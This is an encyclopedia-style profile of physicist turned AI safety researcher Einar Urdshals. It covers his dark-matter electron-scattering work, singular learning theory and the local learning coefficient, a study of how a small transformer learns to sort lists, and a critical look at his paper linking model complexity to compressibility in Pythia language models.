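# Einar Urdshals: from dark matter physics to singular learning theory

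## From dark matter physics to AI safety research, up to 2024

Einar Urdshals is an AI safety researcher who trained as a theoretical physicist. He did his doctorate at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, on how dark matter would disturb the electrons in a detector. He then joined Timaeus, a research organisation that studies neural networks using a branch of mathematical statistics called singular learning theory. His AI papers, all co-written, cover a small transformer (the network design behind language models) that learns to sort lists, the compression of language models, and the stages of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward.

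### Dark matter and electrons

Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, but astronomers have so far detected it only through its gravity. The leading hypothesis is that it consists of undiscovered particles. Some of these should be passing through the Earth all the time, and physicists have built detectors deep underground to catch the rare one that strikes an atom. For decades they looked mainly for the recoil of an atomic nucleus, but they have not found dark matter this way. *Dark matter electron interactions in detector materials* (Urdshals, 2024) gives one possible explanation, which is that the particles are too light to give a nucleus a noticeable push.

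For such light dark matter, an electron is a better target than a nucleus. A particle of 10 MeV (10 million electronvolts, about a hundredth of the mass of a proton) arriving at 788 km/s, roughly the top speed for dark matter bound to our galaxy, carries about 35 electronvolts (eV) of kinetic energy. If it hits a silicon nucleus head-on, it transfers only about 0.05 eV, much as a table-tennis ball barely moves a bowling ball. An electron is light enough to absorb a good part of the energy, and it needs only 1.2 eV to cross silicon's band gap. It can then move through the crystal, leaving a positive "hole" behind, and a detector can register the electron and hole. Because an electron is about four orders of magnitude lighter than a nucleus, experiments of this kind can search for particles up to four orders of magnitude lighter than the older ones could.

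To interpret a signal, or the lack of one, experimenters need to know how often a given kind of particle would excite electrons in a given material. They usually assumed the dark photon model, in which a hypothetical relative of the ordinary photon carries the force between dark matter and electrons. In that model, a single "response function" describes everything about the crystal that affects this rate.

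Catena, Emken and colleagues (2021), in *Crystal responses to general dark matter-electron interactions*, with Urdshals among them, dropped that assumption. They started from a list of 14 basic forms that a slow collision between a dark matter particle and an electron can take, and expanded the amplitude of the process (the quantity whose square gives the probability) in the momentum that the electron already has. In simplified notation:

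amplitude ≈ A · f + B · g

A and B come from the dark matter model, and f and g from the material. f measures how much the electron's wave functions before and after the collision overlap, once the momentum transferred is included. The vector g is the same overlap weighted by the electron's own motion. In the dark photon model, the force depends only on the momentum transferred, not on the electron's motion, so B is zero and squaring the amplitude leaves one response function, |f|². If the dark matter particle has a magnetic dipole moment, for example, B is not zero. Squaring the amplitude then also produces a cross term between f and g and terms in g alone. Because g is a vector, it can enter through its length or through its component along the momentum transferred. Catena and colleagues counted at most five independent response functions for silicon and germanium, four of them previously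 unknown.

Urdshals (2023), in *Dark matter electron interactions in detector materials*, gives seven functions rather than five, probably because the earlier calculation used a shortcut. The count of five holds if one simplifies the average over dark matter velocities and discards directional information. Without the shortcut, there should be up to five scalar and two vectorial functions, or seven in total, according to Catena, Emken and colleagues (2023) in *Direct searches for general dark matter-electron interactions with graphene detectors*.

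In *Dark matter - electron interactions in materials beyond the dark photon model*, Catena, Cole and colleagues (2022) tested whether only contrived models need the extra response functions. They worked through a range of models in which the dark matter particle has spin 0, 1/2 or 1, and eight of their particle theories required response functions beyond the standard one. They then used the null results of four experiments (XENON10, XENON1T, EDELWEISS and SENSEI) to set upper limits on how strongly such particles can interact with electrons. The models are deliberately simplified and don't explain where the particles get their masses, but they are ordinary enough to suggest that the dark photon is a poor default.

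The two works titled *Dark matter electron interactions in detector materials* are separate theses. Urdshals wrote the first, in 2023, for the licentiate, a Swedish degree between the master's and the doctorate, and it rests on the silicon and germanium work. The second, from 2024, is the doctoral thesis. It extends the modelling to liquid xenon, already in use in large detectors, and to graphene and carbon nanotubes, which are still at the research stage. (Chalmers records the year of each thesis but not the day of the defence.)

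Graphene was simpler to model than the crystals because the collision throws the electron out of the sheet, and the electron can then be treated as a free particle. The calculation splits into one factor for the dark matter and the free electron and another for the material, and Catena and colleagues needed only a single response function to cover every form of dark matter they considered. Graphene appeals to experimenters because it is flat. As the Earth turns, the stream of dark matter meets the sheet at a changing angle, so the rate of ejected electrons should rise and fall over the day in a way that ordinary background noise does not. The second part of *Direct searches for general dark matter-electron interactions with graphene detectors* (2023) applies the method to planned experiments such as PTOLEMY, which is designed mainly to detect neutrinos left over from the early universe.

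A dark matter model this general has 29 adjustable numbers, one for each of the 14 interaction types at short and at long range, plus the particle's mass. The group's program, QEdark-EFT, was too slow to explore them widely. Catena and Urdshals (2024), in *Dark Matter-induced electron excitations in silicon and germanium with Deep Learning*, trained a neural network to imitate the program. The network takes the 29 numbers and returns the rates at which dark matter would create one, two, three or four electron-hole pairs. It has 37,701 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For each of the two materials, they trained it on 4.2 million examples that QEdark-EFT had computed from randomly drawn models.

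The network computed a million rates in about 30 seconds on a laptop, some five orders of magnitude faster than before. Its average error on new random examples was below 3%. In a harder test on three physically motivated interactions absent from the training data, it mostly stayed within about 10% of the direct calculation. The largest error exceeded 30%, in silicon, for a 5 MeV particle with a magnetic dipole moment. That is accurate enough to scan many models quickly, though researchers would want to rerun the interesting ones with the slow program.

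### The move into AI safety

Urdshals first worked on AI safety through AI Safety Camp, a programme in which small teams take on research projects. According to ERA's *Our Fellows*, his research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network) and agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) began there. ERA runs research fellowships in AI safety and governance, in which each fellow takes charge of one concrete problem. Urdshals's project was "Singular Learning Theory analysis of algorithmic transformers", where algorithmic transformers are those trained on a small, exactly defined task.

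The fellowship almost certainly took place in 2024. ERA's entry gives no year, but it describes the doctorate as recently completed, and the paper that grew out of the project appeared in January 2025.

In that paper, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) thank ERA for support in the first stages and the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI risk, for funding parts of the research period. They give no amount or dates for the grant. Rudolf Laine mentored them at the start, and Jesse Hoogland supervised the project throughout. Hoogland had led a 2024 study of how transformers develop during training and co-wrote DevInterp, the Timaeus software used for the paper's main measurements. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician then at the University of Melbourne, was among those who commented on the work.

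By the time of the paper, Urdshals listed both ERA and Timaeus as his affiliations. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* also lists him at Timaeus, but gives no job title or starting date. Timaeus described itself in its launch announcement as a remote-first organisation for technical AI alignment, working on singular learning theory and developmental interpretability, and it aimed to train researchers as well as do research. Murfet had worked on algebraic geometry and mathematical logic before turning to statistical learning theory. He left academia in early 2025 to become Timaeus's director of research, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*.

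There is no record that Urdshals took part in the three-month fellowship that PIBBSS held in London from June to September 2024, and he is not among the twelve fellows it names. The fellowship would have fit his path, since PIBBSS brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety and one participant, Yevgeny Liokumovich, worked on singular learning theory. Neither ERA's short profile nor the paper gives Urdshals's reasons for leaving physics.

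### Singular learning theory and the local learning coefficient

A neural network has many adjustable values, called parameters, and training changes them to lower the loss, a measure of the network's error. The loss landscape can be pictured as a map where each point is a possible setting of the parameters and the height of the ground is the loss. Training moves the network downhill across this landscape.

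Classical statistics deals mostly with regular models, in which different parameter settings give different predictions and the loss rises in every direction around the best setting, like the sides of a bowl. A typical example is a straight line fitted to scattered points, with a slope and an intercept as its parameters. Neural networks are usually singular. For example, a toy network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂ gives the same output at (1, 6), (2, 3) and every other setting on the curve w₁w₂ = 6. This property, called degeneracy, means that the parameters can change in some directions with little or no change in the loss. The Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory (SLT) for such models and set it out in a 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*.

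How degenerate is a particular solution? Counting the flat directions will not settle it, because a direction can be nearly flat, and flat curves can cross. The local learning coefficient (LLC), which Edmund Lau, Murfet and Susan Wei introduced in 2023, goes by volume instead. Let K be the amount by which the loss at some setting exceeds the loss at the solution. Choose a small tolerance ε and ask what volume V(ε) of nearby settings has K below ε. As ε shrinks towards zero, the volume follows the law

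V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a positive constant, λ is the LLC, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which is 1 in the simplest cases. The larger λ is, the faster the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens, so good settings are fewer and must be more precise.

Two parameters are enough to see the law at work. Let both run from −1 to 1, with the solution at the origin.

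Suppose first that K = w₁² + w₂², the regular bowl. The settings with K below ε form a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The area is proportional to the first power of ε, so λ = 1.

Now let K = w₁², so the loss does not depend on w₂. The good settings form a strip of width 2√ε and length 2, with area 4√ε. This area scales as ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. Making one direction flat therefore lowers λ by 1/2. A regular model with d parameters has λ = d/2, and degeneracy can only lower that value.

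The logarithm in the law appears when K = w₁²w₂², which is the loss of the toy network when the right answer is to multiply by zero. Either weight can be zero, so the flat settings form two crossing lines, and there is extra volume around the crossing. The area is 4√ε · (1 − ½ log ε), with the natural logarithm. The power of ε is still 1/2, but m is now 2.

| K | Area at ε = 0.01 | Area at ε = 0.0001 | Area shrinks by a factor of | λ | m |
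|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² | 0.40 | 0.040 | 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 1.32 | 0.22 | about 6 | 1/2 | 2 |

The link between volume and complexity comes from Bayesian statistics, where one weighs all parameter settings by how well they fit the data. With n data points, settings whose K is below about 1/n are practically impossible to tell apart from the best one. By the volume law they occupy a volume of roughly n^(−λ). A region of the landscape therefore gets credit for its size as well as its fit, and to leading order the region that wins is the one with the lowest value of

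n · L + λ · log n

where L is the loss at its best point. A simple solution with a slightly higher loss can beat a more accurate but more complex one while data are scarce. As n grows the first term takes over and the preference can flip. Engineers do not train networks this way, however. They use gradient descent, which follows a single path downhill, and how far the Bayesian account carries over to it is a question for experiment.

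Nobody can compute the volume directly for a network with thousands of parameters or more, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. They start from the trained parameters and take many small random steps, biased towards lower loss and kept near the starting point. Then they measure how much the loss has risen on average and multiply by a factor that depends on the amount of data. The estimate is high in a narrow basin, where almost any step raises the loss sharply, and lower in a broad one, where the steps can go far without raising it much. The method gives the right answers for the two simplest examples, 1 and 1/2, because each bowl-shaped direction adds 1/2 to the estimate and a flat direction adds nothing. The same rule in physics describes how heat spreads evenly over the ways a system can store energy.

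The estimates need some care because the definition assumes that the network is at a local minimum of the loss, which is never quite true in the middle of training. They also depend on the step size and the strength of the tether, so Urdshals and Urdshals searched for settings at which the estimate stopped changing. Like Lau, Murfet and Wei, they trust the order of the estimates at different points in training more than their values.

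An ordering is enough for developmental interpretability, which studies a network's internal structure by following how it forms during training. Urdshals and Urdshals compare the approach to the study of embryos. Researchers save copies of the network as it learns and estimate the LLC of each one. When the LLC curve bends, they examine the copies from before and after the bend to find which part of the network changed.

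## How a small transformer learns to sort lists, January 2025

Urdshals and Urdshals applied this method to a network that learns to sort lists of numbers and is small enough to inspect in full. Callum McDougall, an interpretability researcher, had set the network as a public puzzle in October 2023 and then explained how the trained version sorts. His explanation left open how the network learns to do this during training and why it ends up with one internal arrangement rather than another.

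Einar and Jasmina Urdshals are equal authors of the paper. In an earlier forum post on the same project, *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, they write that Einar ran all the experiments and made the figures, while both worked on the interpretation and the text.

### How the network sorts

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. Here the tokens are the whole numbers from 0 to 50 plus a separator, SEP, which makes 52. Language models stack many layers, each with a set of attention heads (components that select earlier tokens and copy information from them) and a block of ordinary neurons. The sorting network has one layer, no such block, and two heads in its standard version. It trained on 150,000 lists, each with ten different numbers in random order, then SEP, then the same numbers sorted. With three numbers instead of ten, a training sequence looks like this:

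8, 3, 5, SEP, 3, 5, 8

From SEP onwards, the network has to predict the next token. Suppose it has reached the 3 after the separator. The right answer is 5, the list's smallest number above 3, and each head finds it in two steps. Its query-key circuit sets how strongly the current token attends to each earlier one. After training, a 3 attends most to the numbers just above it, so 5 gets more attention than 8, and 3 itself gets very little. The output-value circuit then sets how an attended token changes the prediction. In this network it copies the token, so attention to 5 raises the score of 5. At the next position, the same two steps produce 8.

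Each circuit can be written as a table with a row and a column for every token. Row 3 of the query-key table shows how strongly the head would attend to each number when the current token is 3. A head that copies has positive values along the diagonal of its output-value table, where the row and column are the same number. Two heads give four tables, and the authors followed the network's development by watching heat maps of these tables change.

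A single head is enough for this task. According to the forum post, a one-head version reached 100% accuracy after about 100 training steps. A two-head network therefore has more capacity than it needs, and most of the paper is about how the network uses the second head.

### Stages of training

The standard network also learns to sort within roughly the first hundred steps, as the loss falls steeply and the LLC, the measure of complexity, climbs. Both then level off. At this point the two heads copy many of the same numbers.

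Around step 1,000, the LLC starts to fall and the loss drops a little further. The two heads now divide the numbers between them, each copying a few unbroken ranges. The authors call this vocabulary-splitting, where the vocabulary is the set of tokens. On the standard data, the network stays in this state until training ends.

They also trained the network on lists whose numbers lie closer together. In the standard data, neighbours in the sorted list are about 4.7 apart on average. For the second dataset, they repeatedly removed lists with wide gaps until the average was about 2.2. The early stages look much the same, though the heads split the numbers into more and smaller ranges. Unlike with the standard data, the split does not last. The ranges of one head keep shrinking, the LLC keeps falling, and the loss rises on the standard lists, which this network never trained on.

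When that head has almost no range left, the LLC reaches its minimum and the diagonal of the head's output-value table turns negative for every number. The head now lowers the score of whatever it attends to, which is called copy-suppression, while the other head copies everything.

The authors set the boundaries between stages partly by eye, using both the curves and the heat maps. Hoogland's 2024 study set its boundaries at the peaks and troughs of the curves. Using that rule alone would remove the overlapping stage but keep the specialisation stages.

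### Does training favour simpler solutions?

Urdshals and Urdshals read the fall in the LLC as a sign that neural networks have a natural bias towards simpler solutions. Having two heads handle the same numbers is more complicated than having only one head handle each number, and the LLC falls as the overlap disappears.

Another possible explanation is weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks all the parameters slightly at every step and is supposed to encourage simplicity. In a network trained without it, the tables were noisier and the split less clean, especially for numbers above 20. But the LLC still dropped markedly between steps 1,985 and 10,066, and this network reached the lowest loss of any trained for the paper.

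The circuit rank, which roughly counts the independent patterns in the tables, is a cruder measure of complexity than the LLC and would have misled the authors. When they removed layer normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network, the rank collapsed early in training. The tables looked very regular, but the network got only 20% of its answers right. The LLC fell much later, as vocabulary-splitting formed.

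This is decent evidence that training arrives at a simpler solution, but weaker evidence that it does so because the solution is simpler. Vocabulary-splitting also lowers the loss, and gradient descent would move towards a lower loss whether or not the solution was simpler. A cleaner test would need a simpler solution that was no more accurate than the one before it.

The link between splitting and the LLC is also imperfect. When the authors corrupted the training data by randomly swapping neighbouring numbers, the heads did not split the vocabulary and the LLC did not fall, which fits their account. But the LLC also falls slightly in the one-head network, where the vocabulary cannot be split between heads. In the forum post, the authors concede that they had no conclusive evidence that specialisation causes the drop, and that the training algorithm may still slightly favour simplicity without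 weight decay. They also describe a second toy network, which computes running totals. Its LLC rose and levelled off, and the network went straight to its final structure.

### How the data shape the heads

The network that abandoned vocabulary-splitting halfway through training led the authors to look at the gaps between numbers. Suppose the current number is 10 and the list continues with 12 and 15. If one head covers both and copies them equally well, only attention can decide between them. If attention scores also fall steadily as the numbers get larger, then

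difference in score = slope × gap

where the gap between 12 and 15 is 3. Numbers that lie close together therefore need a steeper slope. Within each range, the authors measure the slope as

gradient = (score at the start of the range − score at the end) / length of the range

They average this over the rows of the table, give more weight to ranges that occur often in the training data, and divide by the overall size of the table's values. Relative to that size, a slope can be steeper over a short range than over a long one. Lists with smaller gaps should therefore produce more ranges, each of them shorter.

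The measurements fit this idea well. Across the datasets, the product of mean gap and gradient follows the line 0.004 × gap + 0.468. As the gap grows ninefold, from 2 to 18, the line rises only from about 0.48 to 0.54. The idea also accounts for two earlier results in the forum post. Enlarging the vocabulary to 202 tokens spread the numbers out, and the ranges got larger but no more numerous. More ranges appeared when the lists were lengthened to 20, which packed the numbers closer together.

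The mean gap mainly affects the size of the ranges. Variation in the gaps has more effect on whether the heads split the vocabulary at all. The authors think that lists with similar gaps are easier to sort, so a second head adds little and weight decay shrinks it. A weak head cannot dominate even a small range, but it can slightly correct the other head everywhere, and copy-suppression then appears. If the gaps vary even less, the second head shrinks almost to nothing, which the authors call one-head sorting.

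| Training lists | Mean gap | Variance of the gaps | Final arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten numbers, lists with wide gaps removed | 2.0 | 1.6 | One-head sorting |
| | 2.2 to 2.4 | 2.2 to 2.7 | Copy-suppression |
| | 2.7 to 3.3 | 3.9 to 6.3 | Vocabulary-splitting |
| Ten numbers, gaps limited to a set range | 4.0 to 5.1 | 2.0 to 6.8 | One-head sorting |
| | 5.1 to 5.2 | 7.6 to 10.5 | Copy-suppression |
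| | 5.2 | 10.8 to 11.0 | Vocabulary-splitting |
| 23 or 25 numbers, drawn at random | 2.0 to 2.2 | 1.9 to 2.3 | One-head sorting |
| 4 to 22 numbers, drawn at random | 2.3 to 10.7 | 2.6 to 65.2 | Vocabulary-splitting |

For lists of ten, both ways of limiting the gaps give the same order as the variance rises: one-head sorting, then copy-suppression, then vocabulary-splitting. The thresholds differ between the two methods, though. A variance of 3.9 goes with vocabulary-splitting when the mean gap is 2.7 and with one-head sorting when it is 4.8.

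The mean and variance together don't determine the outcome. Two of the datasets have a mean gap of 2.2 and variances of 2.2 and 2.3, but the first, with lists of ten, led to copy-suppression, and the second, with lists of 23, led to one-head sorting. List length or the exact shape of the distribution must also matter. The authors also expect the strength of weight decay to shift the thresholds, but they did not test this.

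Copy-suppression is hard to undo. When the authors further trained the network that had split the vocabulary on the closely spaced lists, it switched to copy-suppression. In the reverse experiment, the network kept using copy-suppression. They suggest two related reasons. Copy-suppression has a much lower LLC, which means a broader basin in the loss landscape, and they expect a broad basin to be harder to leave. A head's ranges can also shrink gradually until it switches to suppression, but there is no equally smooth way back.

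### Copy-suppression here and in GPT-2

The name comes from *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which studied one attention head in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. After the words "All's fair in love and", the model's earlier layers may predict "love" again because it has just appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues attribute at least 76.9% of the head's effect to this mechanism. It improves the model's calibration, meaning how closely the probabilities it assigns match how often its predictions are right, by reducing naive copying.

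The sorting network already gets every answer right, so the purpose of a suppressing head is less obvious. Urdshals and Urdshals ablated the head by replacing its output with its average over the dataset. Accuracy stayed the same, but the loss rose slightly. The Shannon entropy of the predictions, which is low when nearly all the probability sits on one number and high when it is spread over many, also rose. The head therefore makes the network more confident, whereas the head in GPT-2 reduces overconfidence. Presumably the head suppresses the wrong numbers more than the right one, though neither test shows this directly.

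The authors reconcile the two findings by treating copy-suppression as calibration in general. Extra confidence lowers the loss of a network that is always right, while a language model that is often wrong does better with less confidence. This is plausible, but the two mechanisms differ in an important way. GPT-2's suppressing head is in a late layer and responds to a prediction made by earlier layers, whereas the sorting network's two heads are in the same layer, so neither receives the other's output.

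The difference matters for self-repair, in which one part of a network makes up for damage to another. In GPT-2, disabling the heads that copy also leaves the suppressing heads with less to suppress, and McDougall and colleagues found that this explained 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task. A head that cannot detect the other's output cannot respond in this way. The paper presents the resemblance as evidence for the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks of very different sizes form the same structures, but the evidence is fairly weak.

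### Limits and later work

The authors warn against generalising from a toy model to large transformers. They trained the standard network from three random starting points and found that the number of ranges varied by at most one, but they did not check the other set-ups systematically. They also did not intervene on the gradients, so the near-constant product is a correlation. A direct test would be to alter the slope by hand and see whether the network then sorts a different gap best.

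A shorter version, credited to Urdshals and Nasufi, appeared in 2024 at NeurReps, a workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference. Einar and Jasmina Urdshals also presented a poster with the same title and abstract at a second NeurIPS workshop on 15 December. They posted the full paper as a preprint on 30 January 2025. In it, they thank reviewers of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* for suggesting further experiments, so they had evidently submitted it there. It is unclear whether the journal accepted it, and the csauthors bibliography for Einar Urdshals lists only the preprint.

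There is no known direct test of the claims about gaps, but researchers have since found a similar order of events in other settings. In *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026) analysed a theoretical model in which the heads start unspecialised and then pick up different signals one after another. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), heads trained on a copying task first all converge on the most useful pattern, and one later switches to a different pattern while the others adjust.

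*Attention Head Specialization* (2026) deals more directly with the role of the data. It examines how many training examples the language model BERT needs before its heads specialise in different grammatical relations. But it varies the amount of data, whereas the sorting experiments changed how the numbers were spaced.

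## Complexity and compression in language models, October 2025

The sorting network was small enough for Urdshals and Urdshals to check the LLC against what its two heads were doing. Nobody can inspect a language model with billions of parameters that way, so in October 2025, Urdshals, Edmund Lau, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Daniel Murfet proposed compression as a different way to check LLC estimates. If a simpler solution occupies more volume in parameter space, it should also still work when its parameters are rounded more coarsely.

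According to the contribution statement, Urdshals implemented, ran and analysed all the compression experiments, and Lau developed the theory. Murfet led the project, and the UK government's AI Security Institute funded it. The authors suggest that later work could bound how much information it takes to transmit a given capability, which would help developers decide how to protect a model's parameters from theft. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) cites the paper as *Compressibility Measures Complexity* and lists it as published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

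### Describing data with a model

The theory builds on the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. It recommends the model that gives the shortest total message in a two-part code. The sender first transmits a model M, then the data D encoded with the model's help. In the notation of *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026), the total length is

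L(D; M) = L(M) + L(D | M)

Suppose the data are 10,000 tosses of a biased coin. The sender states the bias, then encodes the tosses with a code that is efficient for that bias. Stating the bias to too many decimal places wastes bits, and stating it to too few makes the encoded tosses longer. With n tosses, the data determine the bias to within about 1/√n, which here is 0.01. The sender therefore has about 100 possible values and needs log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to specify one, which equals ½ log₂ n. In a regular model, each of the d parameters takes about this many bits, so specifying the model takes about (d/2) log₂ n bits.

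Murfet had pointed out in 2024 that the usual link between description length and Bayesian simplicity applied only to regular models. The new theorem extends it to singular models such as neural networks, for which there is a two-part code whose excess length is

R = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + O(1)

The excess is relative to the code that a sender who knew the true distribution would use. Here λ and m are the learning coefficient and multiplicity from the volume law, and O(1) is a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. For a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so the excess has its classical value whatever the data, while for a singular model it is smaller and depends on the data.

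To prove this, the authors make a finite list of distributions such that every distribution in the model is within about 1/n of one on the list. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra length per data point from encoding with the wrong distribution. Each entry gets a codeword of length −log V, where V is the share of parameter volume it represents. An entry with a quarter of the volume gets a 2-bit codeword, and one with a thousandth gets a codeword of about 10 bits.

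The volume law gives an entry near the truth a V of roughly n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1), so −log V gives the first two terms of the theorem. Using that entry to encode n data points adds about n × 1/n to the code length, which is a constant. A finer list would lengthen the names without shortening the encoded data, and a coarser one would lengthen the encoded data by more than it shortened the names.

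The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that the model can represent the true distribution. Successive words in a text depend heavily on one another, so the authors treat each full context window (the stretch of text the model processes at once) as one data point. They say the framework does not yet explain what a model gains from fine-tuning or reinforcement learning after its initial training.

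### Bits per parameter

Engineers don't compress language models with the code in the theorem. They commonly use quantization, which rounds each parameter to one of a small number of allowed values. To connect the two, the authors put a small cell of width h around the trained parameters. Its volume is proportional to h^d. Rounding is safe if the whole cell lies in the region where the loss rises by at most ε. The authors replace this with a looser condition, that the cell should have no more volume than the region:

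h^d ≤ ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The number of levels per parameter grows like 1/h. Taking logarithms at the point of equality, and keeping only the leading term, gives the number of bits per parameter:

b ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε)

With two parameters and ε = 2⁻⁸, log₂(1/ε) is 8. The budget then depends only on λ:

| Example of K, the rise in loss | λ | Bits per parameter | Bits in total |
|---|---|---|---|
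| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
| w₁⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 2 |

This step is a heuristic and not part of the theorem, because a region can have enough volume but the wrong shape. When K = w₁² and both parameters run from −1 to 1, the good settings form a strip 1/8 wide and 2 long. A square with the same area has sides of 1/2, so it sticks out of the strip. Keeping w₁ inside takes 16 levels, or 4 bits, while w₂ needs none. The total of 4 bits is right only for a scheme that gives w₂ no bits. Ordinary quantization gives both parameters the same number of levels, so it uses 8 bits, about as many as the regular bowl needs. The theory therefore does not guarantee that a lower λ makes a network easier to quantize in the ordinary way, and the experiments test whether it does.

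### The Pythia experiments

Pythia is a suite of open language models. Its developers trained every model on the same data in the same order and saved copies, called checkpoints, throughout training. Urdshals and the other authors used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000.

For each checkpoint, they chose a range from −r to r, moved any parameter outside it to the nearest end, and rounded the rest to evenly spaced values. With seven allowed values, for example, a parameter could be 0, ±r/3, ±2r/3 or ±r. They searched for the r that gave the lowest loss. They then made the rounding coarser to find the smallest number of allowed values at which the loss rose by no more than 0.5.

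A loss increase of 0.5 is large. If the loss is in natural-logarithm units, as is standard, the model gives the correct next token about 40% less probability on (geometric) average. The authors chose this tolerance because the loss curves bend sharply around it. Other tolerances gave similar patterns.

As training went on, the LLC estimate generally rose and the models needed more levels. Plotted against each other, the two quantities fell close to a straight line over long stretches of training, with an R² of 0.98 or more. (R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit.)

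But the authors fitted these lines only to selected checkpoints. They left out some points without giving a rule for choosing them, and they excluded everything after step 90,000 because the original training runs appeared unstable. For the 14-million and 70-million models, they also dropped step 90,000, where their quantization algorithm failed. An R² calculated after such choices overstates how well a line describes all of training.

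Training time is a bigger concern, because two quantities that both rise steadily during training will correlate strongly even if they are largely unrelated. When the authors plotted the number of levels against the training step instead of against the LLC, the curves looked much the same.

The other compression methods gave weaker support:

- **Factorisation** replaces a large matrix of parameters with a product of smaller ones. Models with a higher LLC mostly had to keep a larger fraction of their parameters, but for the 6.9-billion model the curve flattened late in training.
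- **Added noise** gave mixed results. When the noise was proportional to each parameter, models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less of it, as expected. With noise of the same size for every parameter there was no such simple pattern, perhaps because the parameters themselves change in size during training.
- **Pruning** removed randomly chosen attention heads, followed by 1,000 steps of retraining. The loss curves were so ragged that the authors did not compare them with the LLC.

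They also tried quantization with r fixed at the largest parameter. The number of levels still rose with the LLC, but the straight-line fits were worse.

### Does the formula predict a straight line?

The authors present the straight lines as what the bit-budget formula leads one to expect. But the formula makes the number of bits linear in λ, and the number of bits is the logarithm of the number of levels. The levels themselves should grow exponentially:

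levels ∝ (1/ε)^(λ/d)

The main figure plots the number of levels rather than bits. This makes little difference over a short enough range, where any smooth curve is nearly straight. If the number of levels rises threefold along an exact exponential, a straight line through evenly spaced points still has an R² of about 0.98. The fits therefore can't be used to distinguish a straight line from an exponential unless the number of levels rises by well over a factor of three.

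The formula predicts the size of the effect much less accurately. A tolerance of 0.5 makes log₂(1/ε) equal to 1, and λ cannot exceed d/2, so the leading term is at most half a bit per parameter. Even if λ went from zero to its maximum during training, the number of levels would rise by a factor of only √2 (about 1.4). The actual LLC estimates are in the hundreds. For a model with a billion parameters, an LLC of 300 gives a negligible 0.0000003 bits per parameter.

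The formula is derived for ε much smaller than 0.5. At a tolerance of 0.5, the constants that the derivation drops could easily matter more than the term it keeps. The experiments support the claim that checkpoints with a higher LLC are harder to compress, but they don't confirm the formula.

### How far to trust the LLC estimates

Written as a formula, with w* for the trained parameters, the sampling method gives:

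estimate = nβ · (average loss of the samples − loss at w*)

The sampler draws a setting w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβ · L(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²)

The factor nβ controls how strongly sampling is weighted towards a low loss L, and γ is the strength of the tether to w*. For Pythia, the authors set nβ to 30 and γ to 300. They ran four sampling chains for each checkpoint, each with 200 steps, or 100 for models with a billion parameters or more. The step size ranged from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for the largest, for which a single estimate took about 3.5 hours on an H200, a high-end data-centre chip.

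The choice of β should cancel out in theory, but it changes the result in practice, and the one value with a theoretical justification made the sampling unstable. The authors therefore compare estimates only within a single model, with the same settings throughout training. They also describe values in the hundreds as unrealistic for networks of this size.

Those values also imply that the samples are not very local. With nβ at 30, an estimate of 100 means that the sampled models' loss is on average 3.3 higher than the trained model's. The compression tests stopped at a rise of 0.5, so the sampler is measuring the landscape well outside the region where the model still works.

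Ji and colleagues found the same problem directly in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, using different sampler settings. Standard sampling moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. When they tightened the tether enough to prevent this, the samples gave almost no information about the loss because they mainly reflected the tether.

They then measured how the loss changed near the trained parameters by disturbing one component of the network at a time on a bracket-matching task. For very small disturbances, the rise in loss matched a prediction from ordinary curvature to within 0.04%. If curvature explains nearly everything at close range, compressibility might track curvature as well as it tracks the LLC. Rounding and sampling both measure how much the loss rises when the parameters are disturbed, so some correlation between them is unsurprising.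 Urdshals and the other authors did not compare the LLC with plain curvature. In the measurements by Ji and colleagues, however, curvature fell for much of training, whereas the LLC of most Pythia models rose, so curvature may not be a full substitute for the LLC.

The baseline in the formula, the loss at w*, can also bias the estimate. A checkpoint from the middle of training is not quite at a local minimum, so some nearby settings have a lower loss, which lowers the estimate and can make it negative. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, avoids the baseline by measuring how much the loss varies between samples. Evaluating the loss on small batches adds noise to this variance, so the measurement needs a correction. In small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, that noise made up 77.5% of the measured variance at one point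 in training.

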